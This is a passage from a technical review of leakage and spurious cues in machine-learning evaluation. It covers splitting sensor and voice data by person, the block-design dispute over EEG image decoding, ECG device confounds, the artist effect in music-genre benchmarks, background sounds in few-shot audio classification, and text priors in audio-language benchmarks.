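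Comparing recordings of the same patient at different times controls for more differences between recordings. Kafentzis and Arvaniti point out that sex, anatomy and habitual voice stay fixed, and age nearly so. One study they describe collected daily recordings at home from 73 people with asthma or COPD and captured 38 flare-ups. If patients keep using the same phone in the same room, the recording conditions also stay nearly constant. But someone may record from bed during a flare-up, which would change those conditions. The patients in such a study also already have a diagnosis, so good results would not show that the model can detect the disease in undiagnosed people.

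## Recognising the person or the session in body and motion signals

Recording the same patient repeatedly keeps many accidental differences constant, but it also makes leakage easier. Each person's walk, voice and heartbeat are distinctive, so a model trained on some of a person's recordings can recognise that person in the rest and repeat the diagnosis it learned for them.

Suppose ten people, five with Parkinson's disease, each record their walk ten times with a phone in their pocket. Suppose also that the disease has no effect on these recordings. A simple model labels each test recording by finding the most similar training recording and copying its diagnosis.

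If the researchers put 80 random recordings in the training set and 20 in the test set, the training set has about eight recordings of each person. The training recording most similar to a test recording nearly always comes from the same person, so the model scores close to 100%. If they instead train on eight people and test on one patient and one healthy person, the most similar recording comes from someone else, who is as likely to be ill as healthy, so the expected score is 50%.

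That 50% is an average over many such splits. A person's ten recordings resemble each other, so the model will usually make the same prediction for all of them, and a single test on two people will tend to give an accuracy of 0%, 50% or 100%. Testing the model on 20 recordings from two people is therefore little better than testing it on two recordings.

### Splitting by recording or by person

Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017), in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, compared splitting by recording with splitting by person on a public dataset. Thirty people carried a smartphone while they sat, stood, lay down, walked and went up and down stairs. The researchers trained a random forest to recognise the activity from 2.56 seconds of motion data. When they split by recording, the error was about 2%, however many people they included. When they split by person,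 the error was 27% if they trained on one person and tested on another. With all 30 people, it fell to 9% when they trained on half of them and about 7% when they trained on 29.

All 30 people did all six activities, so recognising a person did not reveal the label. The model could still benefit from training on examples of the same person climbing stairs, and from the close similarity between neighbouring stretches of the same walk. This leakage is milder than in diagnosis, where each person has only one label.

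For diagnosis, Saeb and colleagues used a simulation. They generated every feature of every recording as a weighted sum of four parts:

$$\text{value} = aD + bP + cR + dF$$

Here $D$ is 1 for patients and −1 for healthy people, $P$ is a random value that stays the same in all of a person's recordings, $R$ changes from one recording to the next, and $F$ belongs to the feature itself. A large $b$ makes people easy to tell apart. The researchers also tested each model on ten newly generated people to find its true error. Splitting by person estimated this error closely, while splitting by recording greatly underestimated it. The gap shrank as the number of people rose from 4 to 32, because individuals became harder to recognise.

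Saeb and colleagues then reviewed 62 papers that used phones or wearable sensors to predict clinical outcomes. Of these, 28 had split their data by recording. Among the 47 papers with usable accuracy figures, the median error was 5.6% for those that split by recording and 13.0% for those that split by person. The papers studied different conditions with different sensors, so the split may not explain the whole difference.

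*Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al* (Little, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2017) combines the views of Saeb et al.'s two reviewers, Max Little and Gaël Varoquaux, with a reply from the original researchers. Little argues that splitting by person can make a model look worse than it is, because people differ so much that removing one from training may remove part of the pattern the model needs. He supports this with a Parkinson's voice dataset in which each person's distribution of one feature differed significantly from that of everyone else.

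But a new patient will also differ from everyone in the training set. If the model does badly on unfamiliar people because it was trained on too few, it will do badly on new patients too, so the lower score is the relevant one. Saeb and colleagues reply that splitting by recording would let a model diagnose Parkinson's from the length of a person's nose, and say they would like to bet against any start-up that relies on it.

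Little makes a stronger argument when he says that splitting by person doesn't remove other confounders, such as an age difference between patients and healthy people. He recommends trying both splits and looking for the cause of any difference in the results.

### Shuffling the diagnoses

A score could fall after splitting by person because the leakage is gone or because the training data has too little variety. Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues measured the leakage directly in *Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications* (2019). They shuffled the diagnoses among the people in a dataset but gave all of one person's recordings the same new label. They then split by recording and trained as usual. The shuffled labels have nothing to do with the disease, so an average AUC above 0.5 over many shuffles must come from recognising people.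 In the example with ten people, the model would still score close to 100%.

They applied this to mPower, a study in which people with and without Parkinson's recorded themselves on their phones. The smallest voice dataset had 11 men with the disease and 11 without, matched on age, who had each made at least 100 recordings. When the diagnoses were shuffled 1,000 times, the AUCs centred on 0.95. The AUC with the real diagnoses fell in the middle of the shuffled results, so the model did about as well as it would have by recognising the speakers alone. The voice may still contain signs of Parkinson's, but they could add little to a score that recognition had already brought to 0.95.

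The result differed for a task in which 22 men tapped the phone's screen. Recognising individuals again raised the AUC for shuffled diagnoses above 0.5, but the AUC for the real diagnoses was near the top of the range that shuffling produced. The model had therefore learned something about the disease as well as the individuals.

The AUC from shuffled labels fell as the datasets grew to as many as 240 people for voice and 290 for tapping. Chaibub Neto and colleagues attribute this to the larger number of people to tell apart. But they had also lowered the minimum number of recordings per person from 100 to 10, which gave the model fewer examples of each person, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

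Another way to measure the leakage is to train a model to identify the person. In a study of movement in autism, *Identifying the signature of prospective motor control in children with autism* (2021), classifiers trained this way identified every child correctly. *Quantifying Subject-Identity Variance in Spectral EEG Features* (2026) applied the idea to depression, using electroencephalography (EEG), which measures voltages on the scalp. The researchers trained a classifier to identify people, without using any diagnoses, and then looked up the diagnosis of each person it predicted. This gave an AUC of 1.000. An ordinary depression classifier had an AUC of 0.9996 when they split the data by segment and 0.939 when they split it by person. Recognition of individuals cannot explain the 0.939, which could reflect depression or some difference in how the two groups were recruited and recorded.

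### Pictures shown in blocks

The time of a recording can also reveal its label, and this is the subject of a long dispute about EEG. In *Deep Learning Human Mind for Automated Visual Classification* (2017), Spampinato, Palazzo and colleagues claimed to recognise from EEG what kind of object a person was looking at. Six people looked at 2,000 photographs from 40 classes, such as dogs, pianos and mushrooms, while 128 electrodes recorded their brain activity. An LSTM predicted the class with about 83% accuracy, compared with 2.5% for guessing. The best earlier result they cited was 29% with 12 classes.

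Each photograph appeared for half a second, and all 50 photographs of a class appeared in a single 25-second block, followed by a 10-second pause. According to the 2016 version of the paper, the researchers put everyone's recordings of the same photograph on the same side of the split, so that a model couldn't score well by memorising the response to a particular photograph. But most photographs from every block were in the training set, so a test photograph had usually appeared within a second of several training photographs of the same class.

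EEG signals drift slowly over minutes, whatever the person is looking at. When the pictures in each class are shown in their own block, a model can learn the state of the signal during that block instead of the brain's response to the pictures. Li, Johansen and colleagues (2020), in *The Perils and Pitfalls of Block Design for EEG Classification Experiments*, argue that this happened with the original data. They first showed that classifiers could reach high accuracy on that data using a single millisecond chosen at random from each half-second. The brain's response to a picture changes over hundreds of milliseconds, so a classifier that works at any moment is probably using something that stays constant.

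They then repeated the experiment with six new people, showing the same photographs both in single-class blocks and in random order. The random version also had 40 blocks with pauses between them, but each block mixed the classes. The table gives the results obtained without filtering out slow changes in the signal.

| Order of photographs | Label to predict | Source of the test photographs | Accuracy |
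|---|---|---|---|
| One class per block | Class | Same blocks as in training | High, as on the original data |
| One class per block | Class | Another run with the classes in a different order | Chance |
| Random | Class | Same blocks as in training | Chance |
| Random | Number of the block | Same blocks as in training | Nearly perfect |

The last two rows use the same recordings with different labels. The classifiers could identify when a person had seen a photograph but not what it showed. The result in the second row comes from one person, the only one who completed a run in a different order.

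Spampinato and colleagues reported removing frequencies below 14 Hz, which would have removed slow drift, but later told their critics that they had not applied this filter. When Li and colleagues applied it to the original data, the accuracy of the original code fell from 93% to 32%, still about 13 times chance. The remaining accuracy need not come from the pictures, because one classifier could still predict the arbitrary block numbers far better than chance after filtering. An earlier version of the critique, *Training on the test set?* (2018), treats the block design as the root cause of the problem, which the missing filter made worse.

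Recording a second session for testing doesn't solve the problem if the classes come in the same order. *Object classification from randomized EEG trials* (2020) points out that the class is still linked to the time since the session began. Li and colleagues found some evidence that this link matters. When they trained on one run and tested on another with the same class order, accuracy on unfiltered data fell sharply but stayed above chance.

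### The reply and later work

The original researchers, Palazzo, Spampinato and colleagues, rejected the critique in *Correct block-design experiments mitigate temporal correlation bias in EEG classification* (2020). They report that signals in their data were only weakly correlated over time and that this correlation contributed little to accuracy. They repeated the experiment with random order and got results at or near chance, which they contrast with those of Li and colleagues. Li and colleagues had also found chance accuracy for the true classes, so the disagreement presumably concerns the arbitrary block labels. Palazzo and colleagues also object that training on one person at a time exaggerates the effect, and that combining everyone's data is more appropriate. This objection does not apply to the filtering and single-millisecond tests, which used the original data from all six people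 combined.

The recordings from the pauses are better evidence for the reply. Palazzo and colleagues found that accuracy was also at or near chance on data recorded between blocks, when the screen was blank. Slow drift should continue into a pause, so it may not be the whole explanation. However, a change in attention that starts and ends with a block could also identify that block.

Even if the reply is right about drift, the block design links the class to everything else that differs between blocks. Crediting the 83% to the pictures would require showing that the model still works when a class appears in new blocks at other times. Neither group achieved this with random order. In *Object classification from randomized EEG trials*, Ahmed, Wilbur and colleagues later collected far more data from a single person and got accuracy only marginally above chance. So EEG may contain some information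 about a picture's class, but much less than the original result suggested.

Recent papers mostly accept the critique. *Brain-to-Image Generation* (2026) states that recording in blocks and splitting by trial can greatly inflate performance. *Seeing Without Seeing* (2026), a review of attempts to reconstruct imagined pictures from brain activity, treats the leakage as demonstrated and warns that experiments on imagination are also vulnerable to it. In one study it describes, the researchers cut each period of imagining into segments before splitting the data, so segments from the same period could end up in both the training and test sets.

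A model's mistakes can sometimes reveal that it relies on when a signal was recorded. *Handwriting decoding as a challenging motor task for EEG Foundation Models* (2026) examined a dataset in which people wrote each letter repeatedly in its own block. The model often confused neighbours in the alphabet, such as f and g, and not just letters with similar shapes. If people wrote the letters in alphabetical order, these neighbours were also recorded close together, so the model may have been estimating the time of recording. The paper presents this as a concern because the errors alone cannot prove it.

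### Devices and hospitals in heart recordings

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity. The recording device affects the signal, and hospitals often use different devices for different patients. In PTB-XL, a public ECG collection, 82% of the recordings from one device are normal, compared with 29% from another device at the same site. If each device supplied half of the recordings, a model that detected only the device could correctly label 76.5% of them as normal or abnormal.

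Mussabayeva, Aimoldin and colleagues (2026), in *PhysioTRACE*, tested whether models use this cue. They took pretrained encoders, kept them frozen and trained two simple classifiers on the vectors from each. The first classifier, $f_s$, learned from the data with the link between device and diagnosis. The second, $f_c$, learned from the same data weighted so that the two were unrelated. The researchers then weighted the test recordings in two ways, once to match the original link and once to reverse it. If $D(f)$ is how much a classifier's AUC falls when the link reverses, then

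$$G = D(f_s) - D(f_c)$$

measures how much of the fall comes from having learned the link. The recordings and the encoder stay the same, so an ordinary domain shift cannot explain the result.

The first test of the method used EEG, where a cue could be created deliberately. EEG voltages are measured relative to a reference electrode, and software can recalculate them for another reference without changing the underlying brain activity. When abnormal recordings were paired with one reference in training, $G$ was between 0.20 and 0.22. Changing only the reference reversed the first classifier's decision on 44.5% of recordings, compared with 13.8% for the second.

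On the PTB-XL devices, $G$ was 0.023 for the encoder ECGFounder and 0.060 for CLEF-Small. For another pair of devices, which had almost no link to the diagnosis, $G$ was practically zero for ECGFounder. The first two values show that both models depend on something correlated with the device, but the effect is much smaller than for the planted EEG cue.

CLEF-Small depended more on the device cue than ECGFounder did, even though its vectors contained less information about the device. Among recordings with the same diagnosis, a classifier could identify the device with an AUC of 0.90 from CLEF-Small's vectors and 0.96 from ECGFounder's. How easily a cue can be read from an encoder's vectors therefore does not reliably predict whether a diagnostic classifier will use it. Similarly, among the encoders tested across hospitals in PTB-XL, one whose vectors contained almost no information about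 the hospital did worst at unfamiliar hospitals, while the two with the most information did well.

The device itself probably did not cause most of the dependence. In PTB-XL, the device also varies with the recording date, the hospital's practices at the time and the mix of patients. A model given only age, sex and the year of recording had a $G$ of 0.061, as high as CLEF-Small's. Removing traces of the device from the signal could therefore also remove useful information about the patients. Treatment can create a similar problem. A pacemaker can add sharp spikes to an ECG, and a model could learn to detect those instead of the disease.

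### What to keep apart

The right way to split the data depends on where people will use the model. Varoquaux makes this point in his part of the 2017 exchange, and the EEG experiments extend it to blocks.

| Intended use | How to split the data |
|---|---|
| Diagnosing new people at the same place with the same equipment | By person |
| Predicting the future state of people already in the data | By time, training only on earlier recordings |
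| Diagnosing people at other hospitals | By hospital, with different people in each |
| Recognising what someone sees or does | By block or session, with the order of the classes varied |

Splitting by person is enough in the first case only if patients and healthy people went through the same procedure. It did not help with the Pitt corpus or the dysarthria recordings in the previous section, where the background noise differed between the groups. In the second case, a random split would let the model learn from a person's later recordings before predicting their earlier ones. Music researchers also have to choose whether the same artist may appear in both the training and test sets.

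Splitting by hospital works only if each hospital supplies both patients and healthy people. If all the patients come from one clinic, holding it out leaves no patients to train on. The split also does not remove a cue that occurs at every hospital. In Varoquaux's example, a model estimates age from brain scans, and older people tend to move more in the scanner. The researchers tested the model on a subset of people in whom age and movement were unrelated, because splitting by hospital would not have separated the two.

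The margin of error should also depend on the number of people. One of the EEG test sets used by Mussabayeva and colleagues has 15,312 trials from only four people. Treating the trials as independent would have made the margins of error for the study's measure of recording information 14 to 31 times too narrow.

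## Irrelevant content in music and everyday sound

Music researchers found early on that a classifier can learn to recognise musicians, just as medical classifiers can learn to recognise patients. Most artists stay within one genre, so a genre classifier trained on some of an artist's songs can label the rest by recognising the singer or the band. Researchers call the resulting rise in scores the artist effect.

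A related effect comes from production. Songs on one album tend to share recording quality, audio effects and a sound engineer's mixing preferences, which *Artist filtering for non-western music classification* gives as the supposed causes of the "album effect". The effect also occurs in artist identification. In *Towards Quantifying the "Album Effect" in Artist Identification*, Kim, Williamson and Pilli describe systems that distinguish hundreds of artists with reasonably high accuracy but do worse when the training and test songs come from different albums. The album's sound is a spurious cue to the artist's identity because the artist's next album may sound different.

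The usual remedy is an artist filter, which puts all of an artist's songs in either the training set or the test set. Without one, measured accuracy is too high. Flexer's *A Closer Look on Artist Filters for Musical Genre Classification* shows that some kinds of classifier benefit more than others from the missing filter, so their ranking can also be wrong. Data used to choose features needs the same care. *Evaluation of Album Effect for Feature Selection* notes that the research group behind it had earlier validated its models on other songs from the same albums, which may have favoured models that worked especially well on those albums.

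An artist filter does not control for cues that a whole genre shares. If most of the disco in a collection dates from the 1970s and most of the hip-hop from the 1990s, a classifier can tell the two genres apart by the recording technology of each period, even when no test artist appears in the training set.

### Listening to the data

For many years, the standard test for genre classifiers was GTZAN, a 2002 collection of 1,000 half-minute excerpts in ten genres. Sturm (2013), in *The GTZAN dataset*, counted 100 publications that had used it for evaluation. The collection came without titles or artist names, and apart from his own work, Sturm found only five publications with any sign that someone had listened to the excerpts. All 100 blues excerpts come from just nine artists, but one of those five publications reported the impression that no artist in the collection appeared twice.

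Sturm identified 919 of the excerpts with audio fingerprinting and manual searches, and then catalogued the faults.

| Fault | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copies | 50 | Thirteen pairs in jazz |
| Different excerpts of one recording | 21 | Six pairs in hip-hop |
| Different versions of one song | 13 | A Metallica song and a parody of it |
| Several excerpts by one artist | In every genre | Bob Marley performs more than a third of the reggae |
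| Wrong label | 93 | A hymn sung by Ladysmith Black Mambazo, labelled pop |
| Distortion | About 15 | A reggae excerpt whose last 25 seconds are useless |

To find wrong labels, Sturm used tags that listeners had given the songs on the music service last.fm. He called a label wrong if an excerpt's tags had very little in common with the most frequent tags of its own genre, or matched another genre better. He then estimated that a "perfect" system that always agreed with the listeners would score 94.5%, because it would disagree with some of GTZAN's labels.

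A system that scored higher would have to reproduce wrong labels, which it could do by recognising artists. Of the 59 mislabelled excerpts Sturm used for this estimate, eight are by Simply Red and six by Ani DiFranco, all labelled rock. A classifier trained on half of these two artists' excerpts could learn to label both artists as rock and so match the wrong labels on the other half.

Sturm also measured how the faults affect scores. He trained five systems on half of the data and tested them on the other half, first with random halves and then with an artist filter, both with and without the repeated excerpts. Removing the repetitions made little difference for four of the systems. The fifth, which copies the label of the most similar training examples, dropped from about 63% to 60%. This is roughly the expected drop. About 130 excerpts have a match elsewhere in the data, and a random split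 puts the match in the other half about half of the time, which affects about 65 excerpts. The system would have got 60% of those right anyway, so the repetitions can add about 2.6 points.

The artist filter had a much larger effect, lowering accuracy by 7 to 25 points, depending on the system. MAPsCAT, which lost the most, had ranked second with random halves. With the filter, its results no longer differed significantly from those of the system that had ranked last. This supports Flexer's warning about rankings, and Sturm concludes that researchers cannot tell from the published GTZAN scores which systems are better.

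As with splitting by person, some of the loss may come from less varied training data. With the filter, a classifier learns blues from only four or five artists, and one system's F1 score for blues was 77% lower than without it. The lower score is still the relevant one for performance on new artists.

SRCAM, the system that did best in both comparisons, seemed at first to be good at recognising classical music. But when Sturm looked at its mistakes, he found that it had labelled a Led Zeppelin song as classical, the first movement of a Tchaikovsky symphony as rock, and a mass by the Baroque composer Giovanni Rovetta as metal. Someone who recognises classical music would be unlikely to make these mistakes, although a few errors aren't enough to show which cues a system uses.

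### Is the system a horse?

Sturm's tests with slight equalisation are part of a method he proposed in 2014 to check whether a music system is a "horse", after Clever Hans. A blues song with slightly more treble is still a blues song, so the system's answer should not change. *I Guess That's Why They Call it the Blues* (Kelly and Chockler, 2026) cites his finding that simple changes to loudness or equalisation can affect classifiers.

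If the answer changes, the system depends on something that listeners ignore when they judge genre. As with removing a cue, the answer may have changed only because the recording became unfamiliar, but this explanation is less plausible for smaller changes. Kelly and Chockler also object that making the system change its answer does not show which part of the signal it had been using.

Their own method, FreqReX, looks for that part. It treats a recording $x$ as a set of frequencies $\mathcal{F}(x)$, from which software can rebuild the waveform. For a classifier $N$, a subset of frequencies $S$ is sufficient if the classifier gives the same answer when it receives only those frequencies:

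$$N(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(S)) = N(x)$$

The subset also has to be minimal, meaning that no smaller part of it would do. It is necessary as well if removing it from the recording changes the answer:

$$N(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(\mathcal{F}(x) \setminus S)) \neq N(x)$$

Checking every subset of about 240,000 frequencies is impossible, so FreqReX approximates:

1. It divides the frequencies into groups, runs the classifier on different combinations of groups, and subdivides the groups that affect the answer.
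2. From the results it gives each frequency a "responsibility" score, which is higher if the frequency belongs to a small sufficient subset. It repeats the first step until the scores settle.
3. Starting from nothing, it adds frequencies in order of responsibility until the classifier gives the original answer, keeps giving it for several more steps, and has at least half of its original confidence. These frequencies are the sufficient subset.
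4. It keeps adding frequencies until removing them from the full recording would change the answer.

The method doesn't require access to the classifier's internals. It also doesn't require anyone to suspect a particular cue, although someone still has to interpret the frequencies it finds.

### A fraction of a percent

Kelly and Chockler applied FreqReX to five publicly available classifiers that others had trained on GTZAN. The table gives the average percentage of frequencies that was sufficient for four of the ten genres. The last column gives the labels the classifier most often assigned to a recording after FreqReX had removed the sufficient and necessary frequencies.

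| Classifier | Classical | Hip-hop | Country | Rock | Usual label for the remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AST | 0.37 | 4.67 | 20.42 | 21.90 | No clear favourite |
| Wav2Vec2 | 0.11 | 1.85 | 22.39 | 27.19 | Classical |
| DistilHuBERT, first version | 0.44 | 0.30 | 20.29 | 40.39 | Hip-hop, blues, reggae |
| DistilHuBERT, second version | 2.22 | 0.11 | 15.36 | 27.25 | Hip-hop, blues, reggae |
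| Whisper | 0.20 | 1.14 | 10.38 | 10.51 | Classical |

The smallest of these percentages amount to a few hundred frequencies out of 240,000. Kelly and Chockler conclude that none of the systems appear to use relevant musical knowledge.

But the last column suggests another explanation for the smallest numbers. A classifier with ten genres to choose from has to pick one even when very little sound is left. Wav2Vec2 and Whisper tend to label such remnants classical, which is also the genre for which they need the fewest frequencies. The two versions of DistilHuBERT show the same pattern with hip-hop. So a few hundred frequencies may be "sufficient" because the classifier gives its default answer to almost anything that sparse, and they may not contain the evidence it uses to classify whole songs.

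A second experiment is harder to explain in this way. Kelly and Chockler superimposed the sufficient signals from many songs of one genre and checked whether the classifier still assigned the result to that genre. For rock, which is not a default answer for any of these classifiers, they could combine 73% to 94% of the signals and still get the same classification. They report that the results do not sound like any particular genre of music. Adding up dozens of songs destroys the melody and rhythm but largely keeps the overall balance of frequencies, so the classifiers probably respond to that balance. It reflects the instruments, which are legitimate evidence of genre, but also the production, which causes the album effect.

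Two of the classifiers also relied on frequencies around 8,000 Hz for some genres, including hip-hop, metal and pop. Kelly and Chockler find this curious because that region isn't usually thought to contain musical information. Since 8,000 Hz is also the highest frequency that a recording with 16,000 samples per second can capture, the cue could come from file conversion, but they do not test this.

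### One frequency out of 240,000

The paper's most striking claim is that changing the strength of a single frequency changes the classification 58% of the time. This figure is for the most easily fooled of the five music classifiers, and the figures for the others range from 18% to 48%. These appear to be percentages of successful attacks, not of all recordings. For Wav2Vec2, the figure for changing up to five frequencies is 69%, but attacks that changed up to 1,000 frequencies succeeded on only 55% of recordings, which would be impossible if both were percentages of all recordings. If so, changing one frequency was enough to change the classification of between 9% and 46% of the recordings that a classifier had labelled correctly, depending on the classifier.

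Each frequency in this analysis is a steady tone lasting the whole excerpt, so a large change to one could be easy to hear. Kelly and Chockler therefore also changed frequencies only in short frames of a recording. Some changes that were too small to hear still changed the model's answer. Saving the result as an ordinary WAV file removes many of these changes, because the format rounds each sample.

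An inaudible change cannot alter a recording's genre, so these classifiers fail Sturm's test badly. But each attack searches for whatever change works best against one classifier on one recording. The attacks show that the classifiers are fragile, but they don't show that the classifiers learned a link in GTZAN between genre and an inaudible property.

### Do different classifiers use the same cues?

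If several classifiers all recognised blues by what makes it blues, a fragment sufficient for one should often be sufficient for the others. In *If It's Good Enough for You, It's Good Enough for Me*, Kelly and Chockler (2026) tested this with five genre classifiers, again trained on GTZAN. When a fragment was sufficient for one classifier, another gave the same answer only about 26% of the time, compared with the 10% expected from guessing evenly among ten genres.

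Kelly and Chockler argue that classifiers solving the problem correctly would agree close to 100% of the time, but that standard is too strict. FreqReX stops adding frequencies soon after the fragment is sufficient for the first classifier, so each fragment is close to the minimum that classifier needs. Another classifier could use the same cue and still need slightly more of it. The results fit this explanation, because agreement rose to between 37% and 49% for the larger subsets that are necessary as well as sufficient. A recording can also contain several sufficient fragments, as Kelly and Chockler note, but they tested only one for each recording and classifier.

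The same experiment with detectors of synthetic speech produced more agreement, which the researchers suggest might mean the detectors use genuine information. However, these detectors choose between two answers, so guessing would give 50% agreement. Average agreement for the sufficient fragments was between 30% and 83% on ASVspoof 2019 and between 36% and 55% on In-the-Wild, which is mostly not much better than guessing and sometimes worse. Low agreement is a reason to doubt that the models share a correct understanding of the task, but it does not show which cues they use instead. Models that answer written questions about music may also rely on the wording of the question.

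### Building a benchmark from backgrounds

Everyday sounds rarely occur alone. A microphone that records a crow may also pick up rain, footsteps or a passing aeroplane, and a classifier can learn to recognise those sounds instead of the crow. Some classifiers made this mistake with the planted AudioSet pairs. The experiments with swapped backgrounds come from SpurAudio, the benchmark by Abu Ayoub and colleagues.

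They took clips from five public datasets and divided the classes into foregrounds and backgrounds. They paired each of 38 foreground classes with four backgrounds that were unrelated in meaning but could plausibly occur with it. The backgrounds for coughing, for example, were wind, a vacuum cleaner, a thunderstorm and water drops. They chose the 8-decibel difference in loudness because measurements of everyday listening found average differences of about 7 to 8 decibels in noisy settings.

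Two annotators then rated the mixtures on four criteria, such as whether the background drowned out the foreground or contained other sounds. They kept 16,378 of 50,116 mixtures. This removes accidental sounds, such as a siren in a clip of traffic noise, but it also limits the benchmark to mixtures in which people can easily tell the two sounds apart. A classifier could depend more on the background when the foreground is hard to hear. Abu Ayoub and colleagues found that swapping backgrounds had a larger effect when they made the backgrounds louder.

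Each test covers five of the eight classes kept out of training, with ten clips per class to label. The backgrounds of these clips either match those of the labelled examples or are swapped for ones that may also occur with other classes.

The table gives accuracy with five labelled examples per class, first with matched and then with swapped backgrounds. The columns are frozen pretrained encoders, and the rows are methods for assigning labels from the encoder's vectors.

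| Method | CLAP | AST | Qwen2-Audio | wav2vec 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest class average | 95.3 → 87.0 | 95.9 → 87.4 | 94.7 → 85.0 | 50.8 → 39.2 |
| Baseline++ | 95.3 → 86.6 | 96.4 → 87.3 | 94.9 → 84.5 | 53.4 → 40.5 |
| BPA | 96.4 → 86.9 | 96.2 → 84.5 | 95.8 → 83.5 | 53.7 → 43.4 |
| Label propagation | 97.4 → 95.7 | 97.6 → 95.1 | 98.2 → 96.7 | 47.7 → 36.6 |

Suppose the five labelled clips of a crow all have rain in the background. In the first method, their average then represents "crow in the rain", so a clip of a pig in the rain is closer to it than a clip of a pig without rain would be. The link between crows and rain comes entirely from the five labelled clips, not from anything the encoder has learned. This may be why even Qwen2-Audio, an encoder with seven billion parameters, has this problem.

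The gap between matched and swapped backgrounds grew with more labelled examples. On CLAP, swapping the backgrounds lowered the nearest-average method's accuracy by 3.8 points with one labelled clip per class (from 89.0% to 85.2%) and by 8.3 points with five (from 95.3% to 87.0%). Abu Ayoub and colleagues suggest that additional examples may reinforce the dependence on backgrounds. Another possible reason is that one clip shows only one of a class's four backgrounds, so many of the "matched" test clips would have a different background from it.

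### Length or direction

Abu Ayoub and colleagues offer a geometric explanation of these results. An encoder's vector has a length and a direction, and in their account a background mostly changes the length, while the direction continues to represent the foreground. The squared distance between a new clip's vector $q$ and a class average $p$ depends on both:

$$\|q - p\|^2 = \|q\|^2 + \|p\|^2 - 2\,\|q\|\,\|p\| \cos\theta$$

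Here $\theta$ is the angle between the two vectors. If a background shortens $q$, the distance changes even when the angle stays the same, and the nearest-average method can choose the wrong class. A method that compares only the angles would not have this problem.

Their measurements seem to support the first part of the account. In one small four-layer network, adding a background shortened the average vector from 83.3 to 58.7. The cosine of the angle between a clip's vector and the average for its class without backgrounds fell only from 0.938 to 0.928. Fourteen other networks of the same design gave similar results, and the cosine never fell by more than 0.025.

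This doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, because methods that compare only angles should then lose little when the backgrounds change. Baseline++, which compares only angles, loses 8.71 points on CLAP, slightly more than the 8.32 points lost by the nearest-average method. Baseline, a closely related method that also takes length into account, loses 8.47. Baseline++ also loses slightly more than Baseline on ResNet12, a medium-sized network.

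Ignoring length does reduce the drop in accuracy on the four-layer network, from 12.7 points for Baseline to 6.0 for Baseline++. But Baseline++ is still less accurate with swapped backgrounds, at 59.2% against 63.1%. Its accuracy drops less partly because it was lower to begin with.

The argument also has a gap, because the measurements compare clips with and without a background, while the benchmark compares matched backgrounds with swapped ones. Clips have backgrounds in both benchmark conditions, so length could matter only if some backgrounds shorten the vectors more than others. A small change in angle may still be important if the vectors for different classes already point in similar directions.

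Abu Ayoub and colleagues acknowledge that the background also affects the direction in ResNet12, but they apply the length explanation to the large encoders without measuring it there. The Baseline++ results suggest that in those encoders the background changes the direction enough to cause most of the errors.

### Why label propagation does better

Label propagation nearly closes the gap on three of the four encoders in the table. On CLAP, its score falls only from 97.43% to 95.68%. Unlike the nearest-average method, label propagation receives all 50 test clips at once. It links clips with similar vectors and spreads the labels along these links. A crow clip with an unfamiliar background may not resemble any of the labelled crow clips, but it may resemble another test clip that does.

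Label propagation only works if clips of the same class already form clusters. On wav2vec 2.0, where every method has low accuracy, it loses 11.1 points, about as much as the others. Using the whole batch is also not enough, since BPA does this too and loses 9.5 points on CLAP.

The batch makes the comparison with other methods somewhat unfair. A detector that must respond to one sound at a time doesn't have 49 other clips to compare it with. Even a system that can wait for a batch would rarely get exactly ten clips from each of five known classes. Label propagation may therefore help someone sorting an archive of recordings, but SpurAudio does not show how well it works when some classes are rare or absent.

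### From mixtures to forests and factories

The mixtures in SpurAudio are artificial and lack some properties of real scenes, such as the way a room changes all the sounds in it. Abu Ayoub and colleagues used CLAP to compare their clips with real recordings of the same classes. The average embeddings had a cosine similarity of 0.92 for crows, but only about 0.56 for laughter and sighs. The clips also come from five datasets, so a class may have its own typical recording quality. A classifier could use that cue equally well after a swap, and the benchmark would not detect it.

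The benchmark also cannot show how strongly backgrounds predict labels in practice. Abu Ayoub and colleagues mention wildlife monitoring and machine fault detection as applications, and give the example of a fault that occurs in a factory missing from the training data. They did not test either application, but the recording site could predict the label. Suppose a company trains a fault detector on pumps in two factories, and only the pumps in the first factory have ever broken down. Every recording of a fault then contains the noise of that factory. A detector that relied on this noise would identify every fault in the training data, but it would also raise many false alarms for healthy pumps in the first factory and miss the first fault in the second.

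If a rare frog is recorded at only one wildlife monitoring station, next to a stream, a model trained to detect the frog could learn to detect the stream instead. It would appear to work until someone used it to look for the frog elsewhere. Researchers couldn't test for this by holding out that station, because they would have no frog calls left for training. They could instead record the background at every station when no frogs are calling, then mix clean frog calls with each background. If the model detects frogs in recordings of the stream alone, or detects calls against the stream but misses the same calls against other backgrounds, it depends on the stream.

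## Answering from the question's wording in audio-language models

Unlike a genre classifier, which receives only a recording, an audio-language model also receives a written question, often with a list of possible answers. The wording of the question or the listed answers can reveal which answer is correct.

Developers usually build an audio-language model from an audio encoder, a language model, and a network that converts the encoder's vectors into the kind the language model uses for words. The language model processes the sound vectors and the question as one sequence and writes an answer. Because the language model learned from large amounts of text before it was connected to the encoder, it can often produce a plausible answer without the recording. *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (2026) lists the text model behind each system, and many of the systems released in the first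 half of 2026 started from two families, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3.

*All That Glitters Is Not Audio* (Foo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from MMAU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about speech, music and everyday sound. One question asks for the source of the "moo" sound, and anyone who knows the word can answer "a cow" without listening. The paper uses the term "text prior" for the extent to which a benchmark can be answered this way.

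The link between mooing and cows holds outside the benchmark too, so it is not spurious, but a correct answer doesn't show that the model used the audio. Other text cues are accidents of wording. *MedMosaic* (Rajgarhia, Ojha and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of medical recordings, includes a question about what a patient's vocal pauses reveal. Of its ten options, only the correct one mentions pauses.

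### Taking the sound away

Foo and colleagues tested eight open audio-language models on MMAU, MMAR and MMAU-Pro. MMAR has 1,000 questions meant to require more reasoning, and MMAU-Pro has 5,305 questions, some about recordings up to ten minutes long. The researchers ran each model with and without the recording, and also tested the text model it was built from. They left the recording out instead of replacing it with silence, because silence can itself change a model's answers.

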